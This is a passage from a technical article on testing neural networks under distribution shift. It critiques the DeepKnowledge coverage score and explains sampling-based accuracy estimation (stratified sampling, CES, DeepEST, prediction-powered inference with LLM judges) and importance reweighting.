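DeepKnowledge coverage rose more than plain neuron coverage in four of the five cases, but boundary and k-multisection coverage rose more than DeepKnowledge in all five. If a larger rise means better detection, those two older criteria did better. The data behind this comparison also contain at least one error. ResNet18's reported neuron coverage fell from 71.78% to 67.21% when the researchers added BIM images, but adding inputs can't lower neuron coverage.

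Any extra images would have raised coverage to some extent. In a separate experiment, the researchers measured coverage on a quarter, half and three quarters of each test set. Adding the last quarter of ordinary MNIST images raised LeNet4's coverage by only 2.1 points, from 35.33% to 37.39%, while a slightly larger number of adversarial images raised it by 13.7 points. This difference is good evidence that the score reflects more than the number of inputs.

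But this result depends on how many neurons the tester includes. With the top 30% of candidates, the last quarter of ordinary images raised ResNet18's coverage by 2.6 points, while the adversarial images raised it by at most 0.06 points. A tester using that setting would conclude that the adversarial images added almost nothing new. The researchers also didn't include adversarial images that left the predictions unchanged, which Yuan and colleagues used in their control experiment, so the DeepKnowledge results can't show whether coverage responds to errors or to unfamiliar images.

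Missaoui and colleagues also claim, based on the experiment with partial test sets, that their score correlates positively with existing criteria. But each larger set contained the smaller ones, so all the criteria could only rise or stay level as the sets grew. Only a comparison of sets of equal size could show real agreement.

### Changing only the shifted dataset

The researchers also repeated the neuron selection with different shifted datasets, using 800 images each time. They kept the networks, test sets and other settings the same.

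| Network and source data | Shifted dataset | Transfer-knowledge neurons | Coverage, top 30% | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 29 | 30.23% | 38.32% |
| LeNet1, MNIST | EMNIST | 12 | 71.43% | 49.44% |
| LeNet4, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 24 | 28.89% | 34.30% |
| LeNet4, MNIST | EMNIST | 12 | 66.67% | 50.13% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | EMNIST | 87 | 39.71% | 8.71% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | German traffic signs | 75 | 14.01% | 1.37% |

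LeNet1's coverage changed by 41 points even though the network and its test set stayed the same. Missaoui and colleagues report that using a different shifted dataset changed both the number of neurons selected and most of the neurons themselves. This is hard to reconcile with their description of transfer-knowledge neurons as core units of the network. If a network had one fixed set of neurons that generalise, different shifted datasets should identify roughly the same ones. More plausibly, a neuron can carry over to handwritten letters but not to clothing, in which case each score would apply only to the kind of shift the tester chose.

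The size of the shifted dataset probably matters too. For LeNet1 with Fashion-MNIST and the top 30% of candidates, coverage was 0.35% in the main experiment and 30.23% here. The main experiment had about 170 candidate neurons (10% was 17), compared with 29 here. The 800-image limit is a likely reason for the difference.

Two rows of the table provide further evidence that the program doesn't follow the formula. With Fashion-MNIST, the coverage of LeNet1 and LeNet4 is higher for all the neurons than for the top 30%. Under the formula, adding neurons can't raise coverage unless the existing clusters change, because an extra neuron with c clusters multiplies the total number of combinations by c and the number reached by at most c. Adding up separate groups could raise coverage, because a new group with high coverage can increase the overall percentage.

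### Is it an objective confidence measurement?

A DeepKnowledge score is objective in the modest sense that other testers should be able to reproduce it, because Missaoui and colleagues published their program and case studies. The paper alone isn't enough, because it doesn't specify how to pair the images, how to rank the neurons or how the program calculates its totals. Testers must still use judgement to choose the shifted dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that this choice affects the whole procedure.

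The word "confidence" is harder to justify. The score has no error interval, and the researchers averaged some results over five runs without reporting how much the runs differed. Even if they had, that variation would describe uncertainty about coverage, not about accuracy in deployment. None of the experiments compares coverage with accuracy on naturally shifted data, so they don't give a tester the evidence needed to infer one from the other.

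The body of the paper supports a narrower claim, that the score measures how diverse a test set is with respect to the selected neurons. This can be useful. On LeNet4, plain neuron coverage stayed at 23.80% whether the researchers used a quarter of the MNIST test set, all of it, or all of it plus adversarial images, while the DeepKnowledge score differed between these sets. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test the method on more challenging shifts.

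To justify the stronger claim, a tester could take a network with labelled data from several natural shifts, such as photographs from new cameras. The tester would draw many source test sets of equal size but different coverage scores, and measure the gap between the network's accuracy on each set and its accuracy on the shifted data. The score could be called a measure of confidence if this gap were reliably smaller for test sets with high coverage, including on shifts that were not used to choose the neurons or settings.

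Until someone runs such a test, the most defensible shifted dataset is a sample of the unlabelled deployment inputs. The method permits this, and the selected neurons would then at least relate to the shift that concerns the tester.

### Use on search-and-rescue drones

Missaoui and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in March 2024 and named object detection as a future extension. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes how SESAME, an EU project on dependable robots, used DeepKnowledge to assess tiny YOLOv4, a compact object-detection network that finds people in images from search-and-rescue drones. Missaoui and Gerasimou co-wrote the 2025 paper, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

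Here the method assesses the network's reliability before deployment. In flight, it analyses the neuron outputs for incoming images and estimates how uncertain the network's predictions are. This differs from scoring a test set, because the purpose is to judge whether the detections in the drone's current images are reliable. Another component, SINADRA, combines information from DeepKnowledge or SafeML with the situation on the ground to estimate the risk that the drone has missed someone. If the risk is critical, the drone scans the area again immediately. Otherwise, it can move on.

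Nikolaou and colleagues report 91% availability for the drones and 99.8% accuracy for the search-and-rescue algorithm. The system combines DeepKnowledge with several other safety components, so these figures don't show how much DeepKnowledge contributed. A tester could assess its contribution by using labelled images from the same flights to check whether the detector makes more mistakes when DeepKnowledge's in-flight uncertainty estimates are high.

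## Estimating deployment accuracy from a small labelled sample

A tester who can get correct labels for even a hundred deployment inputs can estimate deployment accuracy directly, without a coverage score. The obstacle is the expense of labelling. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) describe a hospital that wants to use a foreign company's network to classify scans as malignant or benign. The company trained the network on other patients and other equipment, so the hospital has to test it on its own scans. Labelling a single scan correctly can take laboratory tests or a biopsy. Much of the research on sampling is therefore about reaching the same precision with fewer labels.

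### A simple random sample

The simplest design gives every deployment input the same chance of selection, and people label the n selected inputs. The share that the network got right, θ̂, is an unbiased estimate of deployment accuracy θ. Its standard error, the typical distance between θ̂ and θ, is √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 inputs. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval from 84.1% to 95.9%. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples and for accuracies near 100%:

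(θ̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 right out of 100, it runs from 82.6% to 94.5%.

The difference matters most for very accurate networks. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, sampled from a digit classifier whose true accuracy was 99.05%. With a small labelling budget, 18 of 30 random samples contained no mistake at all, so the estimate was 100%. The simple formula then gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval for 50 right out of 50 runs from 92.9% to 100%. (Requirements such as "at most one failure in 10,000 inputs" need bounds designed for samples without failures.)

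The table shows roughly how many labels a 95% interval of a given width requires. It uses the simple formula, which is accurate enough for planning.

| True accuracy | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |

Li and colleagues warn against the common belief that any sample of more than 30 is large enough. If a network gets 27 of 30 inputs right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 74% to 97%, which leaves the network's true accuracy very uncertain. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels.

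The number of unlabelled inputs hardly affects how many labels are needed. Selecting n of N inputs without repeats multiplies the variance, the square of the standard error, by (N − n)/(N − 1). This factor is 0.98 for 200 inputs out of 10,000 and 0.84 for 50 out of 300. The reduction applies only to estimates of accuracy on the batch of N inputs. A tester estimating accuracy on next month's inputs has to treat the batch itself as a sample and leave the factor out.

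### Why this works under any shift, and when it doesn't

The calculation uses no source data. Each selected input comes from the deployment distribution and has its deployment label, so the probability that the network classifies it correctly is, by definition, the deployment accuracy. The interval is therefore valid whether the shift changed the inputs, the class frequencies, or the relation between inputs and labels.

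The tester must sample from the whole deployment population. A hospital that labels only the scans its doctors have already sent for biopsy measures accuracy only on suspicious scans. Similarly, a carmaker that labels frames from one sunny afternoon measures accuracy only in those conditions. The estimate also applies only to the period when the inputs were collected, so a later shift makes it out of date.

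The inputs should be independent of each other too. If a tester labels 50 video clips of 20 frames each, the network will often get a whole clip right or wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between frames of the same clip, the variance of the accuracy estimate is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as for independent frames, so the 1,000 labels give an estimate only as precise as about 208 independent ones would. Labelling fewer frames per clip from more clips would be better.

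The labels contain mistakes. If a network is right on 95% of inputs and the labellers mislabel 3% of them at random, measured accuracy will be close to 92%. A larger sample will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 95%.

### Stratified sampling

A tester often has some idea of where the mistakes are. *Stratified sampling* uses it by dividing the deployment inputs into groups, or strata, and sampling from each one separately. If stratum h contains a share Wₕ of all inputs and the network gets a share θ̂ₕ of its sampled inputs right, the estimate is

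θ̂ = W₁θ̂₁ + W₂θ̂₂ + … .

The stratified estimate is unbiased however the tester divides the labels among the strata, as long as the sample within each stratum is random. Its variance is the sum of Wₕ²θₕ(1 − θₕ)/nₕ over all strata, where nₕ is the number of labelled examples in stratum h.

Suppose a network has high confidence on 90% of inputs and fails on 2% of them, and has low confidence on the other 10% and fails on 40% of those. Its true accuracy is 94.2%. A tester who labels 50 inputs from each group finds, on average, one failure in the high-confidence group and 20 in the low-confidence group. The raw accuracy over the 100 labels is then 79%, about 15 points too low, because half the sample comes from the 10% of inputs where the network fails most often. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of all inputs corrects this and gives 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

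The table compares ways to spend the 100 labels.

| Design | Labels, high / low confidence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 90 / 10, by chance | 2.3 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 90 / 10 | 2.0 points |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 50 / 50 | 1.9 points |
| Stratified, best allocation | 72 / 28 | 1.7 points |

The proportional design does better than random sampling because it fixes the number of inputs drawn from each group. A random sample may contain 5 or 15 low-confidence inputs instead of 10, which shifts the estimate. Li and colleagues describe the effect with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of an outcome into a part within groups and a part between them. In the example, the part between groups is 24% of the total. The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to Wₕ × √(θₕ(1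 − θₕ)), so large groups with unpredictable outcomes get the most. Random sampling would need about 150 labels to match the equal split and 178 to match the best allocation.

The interval can be too narrow when a group's sample contains no failures. If the model fails on 2% of the high-confidence group, there is a 36% chance that 50 labels from that group will include no failures. The accuracy estimate is then about 96%, with a standard error of only 0.7 points, because the usual formula assigns no sampling error to the high-confidence group. This gives an interval of 94.6% to 97.4%, which excludes the true accuracy. A more cautious method is to compute a 97.5% Wilson interval for each group and combine the endpoints with the same weights, which gives about 86% to 97%. This interval is much wider, but 50 labels without a failure don't justify a narrow one when the group they come from makes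 up nine tenths of the population.

### When confidence is the wrong guide

Stratifying by model confidence can also make estimates worse after a shift. Li and colleagues tested a version with three strata, giving 20% of the labels to the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence, 40% to the next 10%, and 40% to the lowest 10%. On ordinary handwritten digits, this reduced the variance to between 0.20 and 0.38 times that of random sampling for three networks.

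Three networks trained on data in which two digits had swapped labels, such as 8 and 0, were between 77% and 80% accurate on correctly labelled digits. They were presumably as confident about the swapped digits as about the others. The variance of the stratified estimate rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling, so stratified sampling would have needed roughly three to four times as many labels for the same precision.

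The allocation alone accounts for most of this. If confidence were unrelated to mistakes, using a fifth of the labels on four fifths of the inputs would multiply the variance by 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25. The estimate would remain unbiased but be less precise. Proportional allocation avoids the problem almost entirely because it never takes labels away from a large group. It is the sensible choice when the tester suspects a shift and has no labels yet to check whether confidence still predicts mistakes.

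### Cross-entropy sampling

Li and colleagues proposed *cross-entropy sampling* (CES), which uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer instead of confidence. They argue that when data shift, these outputs keep their meaning better than the prediction the network forms from them. Engineers already rely on this when they reuse a trained network for a new task and retrain only its final layer.

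A layer of a hundred neurons has far too many combinations of outputs to use each as a stratum. CES instead looks for a sample in which each neuron's outputs are distributed as in the full deployment set S. It divides the range of each neuron into 20 sections and measures the mismatch between S and a candidate sample T by the average cross-entropy over the m neurons:

CE(T) = −(1/m) × the sum of P_S(i, z) log P_T(i, z) over all neurons i and sections z,

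where P_S(i, z) is the share of inputs in S for which neuron i's output falls in section z, and P_T(i, z) is the same share in T. The value is lowest when the two match. The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. It then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that gives the lowest cross-entropy, and stops when the labelling budget is used up. The accuracy estimate is the plain average over the selected inputs.

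In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering angles, CES had 0.375 to 0.708 times the variance of random sampling, so it needed about half as many labels. Unlike confidence-based stratification, it kept its advantage on the networks with swapped labels, where its variance was 0.38 to 0.50 times that of random sampling. It also helped with darkened or partly covered road images and with low-resolution photographs. The advantage was smallest for the digit network that was 98.7% accurate.

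Later experiments have been less favourable to CES. When Guerriero and colleagues compared it with random sampling on five pairs of network and dataset, with 200 labels, CES was clearly more precise for one pair and about equal or slightly worse for the other four. On the hardest dataset, its estimates moved away from the true accuracy as the sample grew from 200 to 800 labels.

Bias may be part of the explanation. Li and colleagues' argument that the estimator is unbiased requires the sample to reproduce the distribution of the whole layer, which 100 inputs cannot do. The algorithm matches each neuron separately, and its search is more likely to select some inputs than others but does not record by how much. If inputs with unusual combinations of outputs are less likely to be chosen and more likely to be misclassified, the plain average will overestimate accuracy, and the error cannot be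 detected from the sample. Guerriero and colleagues found that CES tended to overestimate accuracy, but so did random sampling in their experiments, and for random sampling this can only have been chance.

### Unequal probabilities and the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator

A tester who does record the selection probabilities can use almost any of them. In *unequal-probability sampling*, the tester draws n inputs with replacement, and each draw selects input i with probability πᵢ. The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* of the failure rate is

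(1/(nN)) × the sum of zᵢ/πᵢ over the n draws,

where zᵢ is 1 if the network fails on input i and 0 if it is right. Each failure counts for more the less likely the tester was to find it. With equal probabilities, πᵢ = 1/N and the formula becomes the ordinary share of failures.

In the example with two confidence groups, suppose there are 1,000 inputs and each low-confidence input is nine times as likely to be drawn as a high-confidence one, so that about half the draws come from each group. A high-confidence failure then counts as 1.8 failures and a low-confidence one as 0.2. If 100 draws contain one high-confidence failure and 20 low-confidence failures, the estimated failure rate is (1.8 + 4)/100 = 5.8%, and the standard error is again 1.9 percentage points.

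The estimate becomes unstable when some inputs have a very small chance of being drawn. This can happen when the tester draws inputs in proportion to 1 − confidence, which is a natural choice. If the average of 1 − confidence is 0.05, an input with a confidence of 0.999 has a fiftieth of the average chance of being drawn. If it is drawn and the network got it wrong, the mistake counts as 50 failures, which raises the estimated failure rate by 25 points in a sample of 200. Such failures are rare on source data but may not be after a shift, and the estimated failure rate is then too low in most samples and far too high in a few. The tester can limit this effect by making some of the draws from all inputs with equal probability. If a fifth of the draws are made this way, no failure can count as more than five.

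### DeepEST

Guerriero and colleagues introduced DeepEST in 2021 to estimate accuracy and find many failures with the same labels. A random sample of a very accurate network's predictions contains few failures, so it is of little use to developers who want to repair the network.

The method selects inputs one at a time without repeats, and each result can steer the search. With probability r, set to 0.8, it picks the next input according to weights that connect it to those already selected. The weights come from an auxiliary variable expected to indicate failure, such as low confidence or surprise adequacy, and are zero below a threshold. With probability 1 − r it picks at random from the rest. At step k, input i therefore has the selection probability

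q(k, i) = r × (weights linking i to the current sample) / (the same total for all unselected inputs) + (1 − r)/(number of unselected inputs).

Each step after the first gives its own estimate of the failure rate,

(1/N) × (number of failures already found + zᵢ/q(k, i)),

and the final estimate is the average over all steps. (The first input counts simply as 0 or 1.)

Suppose the weights mark 400 of 10,000 inputs as equally suspicious. Each of the 400 then has a probability of about 0.002 of being drawn at each step, and each of the others about 0.00002. In a sample of 200, a failure among the suspicious inputs adds 0.025 percentage points to the estimated failure rate through the step at which it is drawn, while a failure anywhere else adds 2.5 points. The precision of DeepEST therefore depends on how many failures the auxiliary variable misses.

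The experiments support this. Guerriero and colleagues drew 30 samples of 200 inputs for each of five networks and compared two versions of DeepEST with random sampling. One version uses confidence, and the other multiplies confidence by a term that falls as the input becomes less like the training data. In the table, "error" is the mean squared error divided by that of random sampling, so values below 1 are better than random sampling.

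| Data and true accuracy | Failures found: random / confidence / combined | Error: confidence | Error: combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 / 44.6 / 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 / 65.1 / 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 / 106.1 / 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 / 85.0 / 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 / 131.2 / 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

With only 30 repetitions, two equally good methods can differ by a factor of about two by chance, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The confidence version found by far the most failures but was never more precise than random sampling. The combined version was much more precise on three networks and probably no better on the other two. All five tests used the ordinary test sets, so they don't show how either version performs after a shift.

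### DeepSample and active testing

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, extended this work to a family of designs that differ in how they use the auxiliary variable. One draws inputs with probability proportional to that variable and applies the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. The Rao–Hartley–Cochran design randomly splits the deployment data into n groups and draws one input from each, which prevents repeats. A stratified design forms ten groups of inputs with similar auxiliary values and samples more from the groups where those values vary most. A gradient-based version chooses each input from the group where one more label would most reduce the estimate's variance, and a two-stage version draws a group with unequal probability and then a random input from it.

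The researchers tested these designs, along with random sampling, CES and DeepEST, on nine classifiers and two steering networks, using 200 labels and 30 repetitions. They conclude that DeepEST and the two-stage design estimated accuracy less well than the others, which performed about equally. The two-stage estimate jumped whenever the sample included a failure with a misleading auxiliary value, such as a wrong prediction made with high confidence. In a few cases its error was smaller with 50 labels than with 800, which suggests that the larger samples were more likely to include such a failure.

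The designs differed much more in how many failures they found. On the digit networks, labelling 200 randomly chosen inputs revealed 14.6 failures on average. Sampling in proportion to 1 − confidence revealed 69.8, the Rao–Hartley–Cochran design 70.6 and DeepEST 80.5.

Selecting inputs exactly in proportion to their probability of failure finds more failures but gives no better estimate of how common they are, because the variance of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is then θ(1 − θ)/n, the same as for simple random sampling. In the two-group example, such a sample of 100 would contain about 28 failures instead of 6, with a standard error of 2.3 points either way. Selecting in proportion to the square root of the failure probability spreads the labels more evenly, finds about 15 failures and lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. The first rule is better for a team that wants failures for retraining,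 and the second for one that only wants the accuracy figure.

*Active testing*, a name that Kossen and colleagues gave to their method in 2021, is a similar idea from machine learning. A separate model, updated as labels arrive, predicts how badly the tested network will do on each remaining input, and these predictions set the selection probabilities. The estimate is the average of vₖzₖ over the n steps, where

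vₖ = 1 + ((N − n)/(N − k)) × (1/((N − k + 1)qₖ) − 1)

and qₖ is the probability with which step k selected its input. If every remaining input has the same probability, each vₖ is 1. The formula allows the tester to learn from earlier labels and still get an unbiased estimate, provided every remaining input keeps some chance of selection at every step. A network that is confidently wrong about a new kind of input can still mislead the predictions, and the resulting large weights then widen the error just as they do in DeepEST.

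### The 2026 comparison of fifteen selection methods

The broadest comparison so far seems to show that the effort of choosing which inputs to label is wasted. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods in 30 settings, which combined 13 networks with images, film reviews and Android programs. Seventeen of the settings included a shift, and in most of those, half of each test set came from unshifted data. The budgets were 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels.

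Across the 22 classification settings, random selection had the lowest mean error, 1.97 percentage points. Two methods that choose varied inputs had errors of 2.16 and 2.19 points, and DeepEST had an error of 22.68 points. Random selection took a fraction of a second, while DeepEST averaged about 15 minutes per group of settings.

The result for random sampling matches theory, which predicts an expected absolute error of 2.1 points for a network with 90% accuracy and 125 labels (the average of the four budgets). The DeepEST result is much harder to believe, because an unbiased estimator with 200 labels shouldn't be off by more than 20 points on average.

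Zhang and colleagues define estimated accuracy as accuracy on the selected subset. If they applied this definition literally to DeepEST, they left out its weights. This can be checked from their own figures. The table shows the average number of failures in DeepEST's samples divided by 125, minus the network's true failure rate. If they left out the weights, the reported error should be close to this difference.

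| Digit network and data | Failures in the sample | True failure rate | Difference | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, ordinary | 30.4% | 5.1% | 25.3 points | 25.57 points |
| LeNet-5, ordinary | 27.8% | 1.3% | 26.5 points | 26.35 points |
| LeNet-5, corrupted | 37.6% | 7.9% | 29.7 points | 30.28 points |
| LeNet-5, adversarial | 85.6% | 49.9% | 35.7 points | 36.44 points |
| LeNet-5, changed mix of digits | 27.0% | 1.0% | 26.0 points | 25.43 points |

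The match is too close to be a coincidence, though it can't be perfect because the failure counts are averages over different budgets. The weights were almost certainly missing in classification. Results from the eight steering settings also support this. In those settings, DeepEST's samples contained hardly more large errors than random samples (38.9 on average against 38.3), and its reported error was only 1.95 points. Checking the study's published code would settle the question.

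DeepEST selects a disproportionate number of misclassified inputs, and its estimator corrects for this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepEST does badly because the sample is unrepresentative, but the figure of 22.68 points is the error from averaging that sample as if it were random, like the 79% in the two-group example. It doesn't measure how DeepEST performs when used as intended. A fairer measure of the method's weakness is its worst result in the 2021 experiments, where the squared error was 7.2 times that of random sampling, or a typical error of nearly 5 points instead of 1.7.

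The comparison is more informative about methods designed to use a plain average. CES came first in the three classification settings with label shift, but its mean error over all 30 settings was 5.08 points, against 1.87 for random selection. PACE (practical accuracy estimation), which clusters the inputs and picks representatives of each cluster, had a mean error of 3.29 points. DeepReduce, which looks for a small set with the same neuron coverage and a similar distribution of outputs, had an error of 7.07 points. Guerriero and colleagues note that neither PACE nor DeepReduce guarantees an unbiased estimate.

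Selecting the inputs with the highest surprise gave an error of 73.07 points. Weighting the selected inputs could not correct this, because the other inputs had no chance of selection. The same is true of rules that take the inputs with the lowest confidence.

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing varied inputs to estimate accuracy, but their results give a tester little reason to prefer this to random selection. Random selection had a slightly lower error (1.97 points against 2.19), though the difference may be chance because they ran the random methods only three times in each setting. Its more important advantage is that it comes with a valid interval. Without one, a tester with one sample and no known true accuracy cannot tell an error of 2 points from one of 10.

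### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, leaves the random sample unchanged and adds cheap machine labels for the other inputs. In tests of language models, these labels often come from a second language model that judges whether each answer is right. This second model makes mistakes, so the method uses a small number of human labels to measure its error and correct the accuracy estimate.

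Let yᵢ be 1 if a human finds answer i correct and 0 otherwise, and let f be the judge's verdict or score on the same scale. With n answers that both have assessed and N others that only the judge has, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of f over the N answers) + (average of yᵢ − f(xᵢ) over the n answers).

The average of yᵢ − f(xᵢ) over the n human-labelled examples estimates the judge's bias. Adding it to the judge's average score on the N unlabelled examples gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, even if the judge is poor. The variance is approximately Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n. Since N is usually large, precision for a given n depends mainly on how often the judge and the humans disagree.

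Suppose a judge approves 91% of 10,000 answers. People check another 200 random answers and accept 170 of them, or 85%, while the judge accepts 180, or 90%. They disagree on 14 answers, 12 that only the judge accepts and 2 that only people accept. The judge overestimates accuracy by 5 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 91 − 5 = 86%. Its standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the 200 human labels alone. People would have to label about 370 answers to get the same precision without the judge.

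A judge whose verdicts have little to do with the truth would make the estimate worse than the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, prevents this by multiplying f by a factor λ in both places:

θ̂ = λ × (average of f over the N answers) + (average of yᵢ − λf(xᵢ) over the n answers).

The best λ is Cov(y, f)/((1 + n/N) × Var(f)), which the tester can estimate from the data. If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human labels, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, the best λ is about 0.82, which lowers the standard error only slightly, to 1.8 points.

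*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for evaluating language models and agents with these methods. The paper reports the savings as an *effective sample size*, the number of human labels that an ordinary estimate would need for an equally narrow interval. When N is very large and the tester uses the best λ, the effective sample size is n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. With 100 human labels, it is 110 for a correlation of 0.3, 133 for 0.5, and 526 for 0.9.

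The savings are therefore modest unless the judge is very good. In 2018 Chaganty and colleagues combined human ratings with the automatic metrics of the time in a similar way, for text summaries and answers to questions, and saved only 7% to 13% of the cost, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau and colleagues reported effective sample sizes up to 50% larger in experiments with GPT-4, which corresponds to about 0.6. Better judges should raise these figures. A tester can measure the correlation on the first hundred labels instead of relying on other people's results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares automatic metrics by how much human labelling they save.

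Current work combines the correction with the sampling designs above. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* lists a stratified version, which chooses a separate λ for each group, and active statistical inference, which asks people to label answers more often when the judge is uncertain. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) addresses which answers to label when human and machine labels have different prices. When a score both guides the selection and corrects the estimate, a single figure for the labels saved doesn't show how much of the saving came from each use. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) focuses on this distinction. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) extends the approach to evaluations with many separate tasks. It also cites a paper that equates the method with the difference estimator,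 which survey statisticians used long before language models existed.

The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and relies on the sample being large enough for the errors to follow a bell curve. It is unreliable with 30 human labels, particularly if the judge and the humans disagree on only one or two of them. For small samples, the library offers intervals based on the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to measure how much the estimate varies.

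The method also works for an ordinary classifier, with the network's own confidence as f. The first term is then the mean confidence on the deployment inputs. This is a poor estimate of accuracy if calibration has failed, but the labelled sample corrects it. The labelled and unlabelled inputs must both come from the deployment distribution. Suppose a team finds that a judge overestimates accuracy by 5 points on last year's answers, and applies that correction to new answers, where it overestimates by 15. The corrected estimate will be 10 points too high, even though its confidence interval may be only a few points wide.

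## Reweighting old test results to fit the new data

A tester who can't get deployment labels may still have thousands of labelled source examples. If the deployment data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, the tester can correct the old result by counting some source examples more heavily and others less, as pollsters do when their sample contains too few young people. The correction needs deployment inputs but not their labels. It gives the right answer only if the data have shifted in the way the tester assumes.

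### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Let a(x) be the probability that the network is right on input x. Under covariate shift, the correct label for an input keeps the same probabilities, so a(x) is the same in the source and deployment data. Only the frequency of x changes, from p(x) to q(x). Deployment accuracy is therefore

the sum of q(x) × a(x) over all inputs = the sum of p(x) × w(x) × a(x), with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

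The sum on the right is an average over source data in which each input counts w(x) times. From n labelled source examples, the tester can estimate it as

(1/n) × (w(x₁)c₁ + w(x₂)c₂ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ),

where cᵢ is 1 if the network is right on example i and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a source test set has 800 daytime frames and 200 night frames, and the network is right on 768 (96%) of the daytime frames and 160 (80%) of the night frames. Its source accuracy is 92.8%. If 60% of the frames in winter are night frames, each night frame gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each daytime frame gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted accuracy is (768 × 0.5 + 160 × 3)/1,000 = 86.4%.

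Real inputs don't fall into two kinds with known frequencies, so the tester has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell source from deployment inputs, as in the two-sample test. If d(x) is the probability it gives to "deployment", Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = d(x)/(1 − d(x)) × (number of source inputs)/(number of deployment inputs),

where the numbers refer to the classifier's training data. With equal numbers, a good classifier gives the night frames d = 0.75, which again makes their weight 3. The classifier's probabilities must be well calibrated, especially near 1, because a change in d from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the weight. The tester should also train the classifier on one part of the source data and compute the weighted accuracy on another part, since classifiers tend to be overconfident about examples they have already seen.

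### Mandoline: weighting only what matters

The classifier can separate source data from deployment data using a difference that has no effect on accuracy. If new cameras leave a faint pattern in every image, for example, it may identify every source image as old and give them all weights close to zero. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example with two features. The first affects accuracy and shifts moderately. The second has no effect on accuracy but lies between 0 and 1 in the source data and between −1 and 0 in deployment. No source input could occur in deployment, so every weight is zero and the estimated accuracy is 0%. Weighting by the first feature alone gives the correct accuracy.

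Mandoline lets people who know the application choose which properties of the inputs to use for weighting. They write *slicing functions*, short rules that return yes or no for each input. For film reviews, one rule might check whether the text contains the word "not". Mandoline then compares how often each result occurs in the source and deployment data and computes weights from the results instead of the raw inputs.

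Ten yes-or-no rules have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many to estimate separately from a small test set. Mandoline therefore fits a simpler formula, in which each rule contributes one number to the logarithm of the weight, and each pair of rules that the tester marks as related contributes another. Since a rule can belong to only one pair, ten rules need at most 15 numbers. The tester can also state how often a rule gives a wrong answer, and Mandoline corrects the weights for those errors.

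Chen and colleagues report errors up to three times smaller than those of standard importance weighting when the rules captured the whole shift, and up to two times smaller when the rules were noisy and incomplete. But if accuracy depends on a shifting property that no rule captures, the estimate stays biased however much data the tester collects. For example, a tester who writes rules for weather and time of day but forgets that the new city has more cyclists will get a confident estimate that doesn't account for them.

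### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Under label shift, the tester weights classes instead of inputs. This requires the class frequencies in deployment, which are unknown. The tester can estimate them by counting the network's predictions and correcting the counts for its mistakes, using how often it makes each kind of mistake on the source data.

Suppose a network is right on 95% of class 1 and 70% of class 2. The source data are half and half, so source accuracy is 82.5%. In deployment, the network predicts class 1 for 43% of the inputs. These predictions include 95% of the true class 1 inputs and 30% of the class 2 inputs. If s is the true share of class 1, then

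0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.43,

which gives s = 20%. Deployment accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. The class weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

The same method works for any number of classes. Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of source examples that belong to class j and receive the prediction i. These shares form the *confusion matrix*. If ωⱼ is the weight of class j and mᵢ is the share of deployment inputs with the prediction i, then

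Cᵢ₁ω₁ + Cᵢ₂ω₂ + … = mᵢ for every class i.

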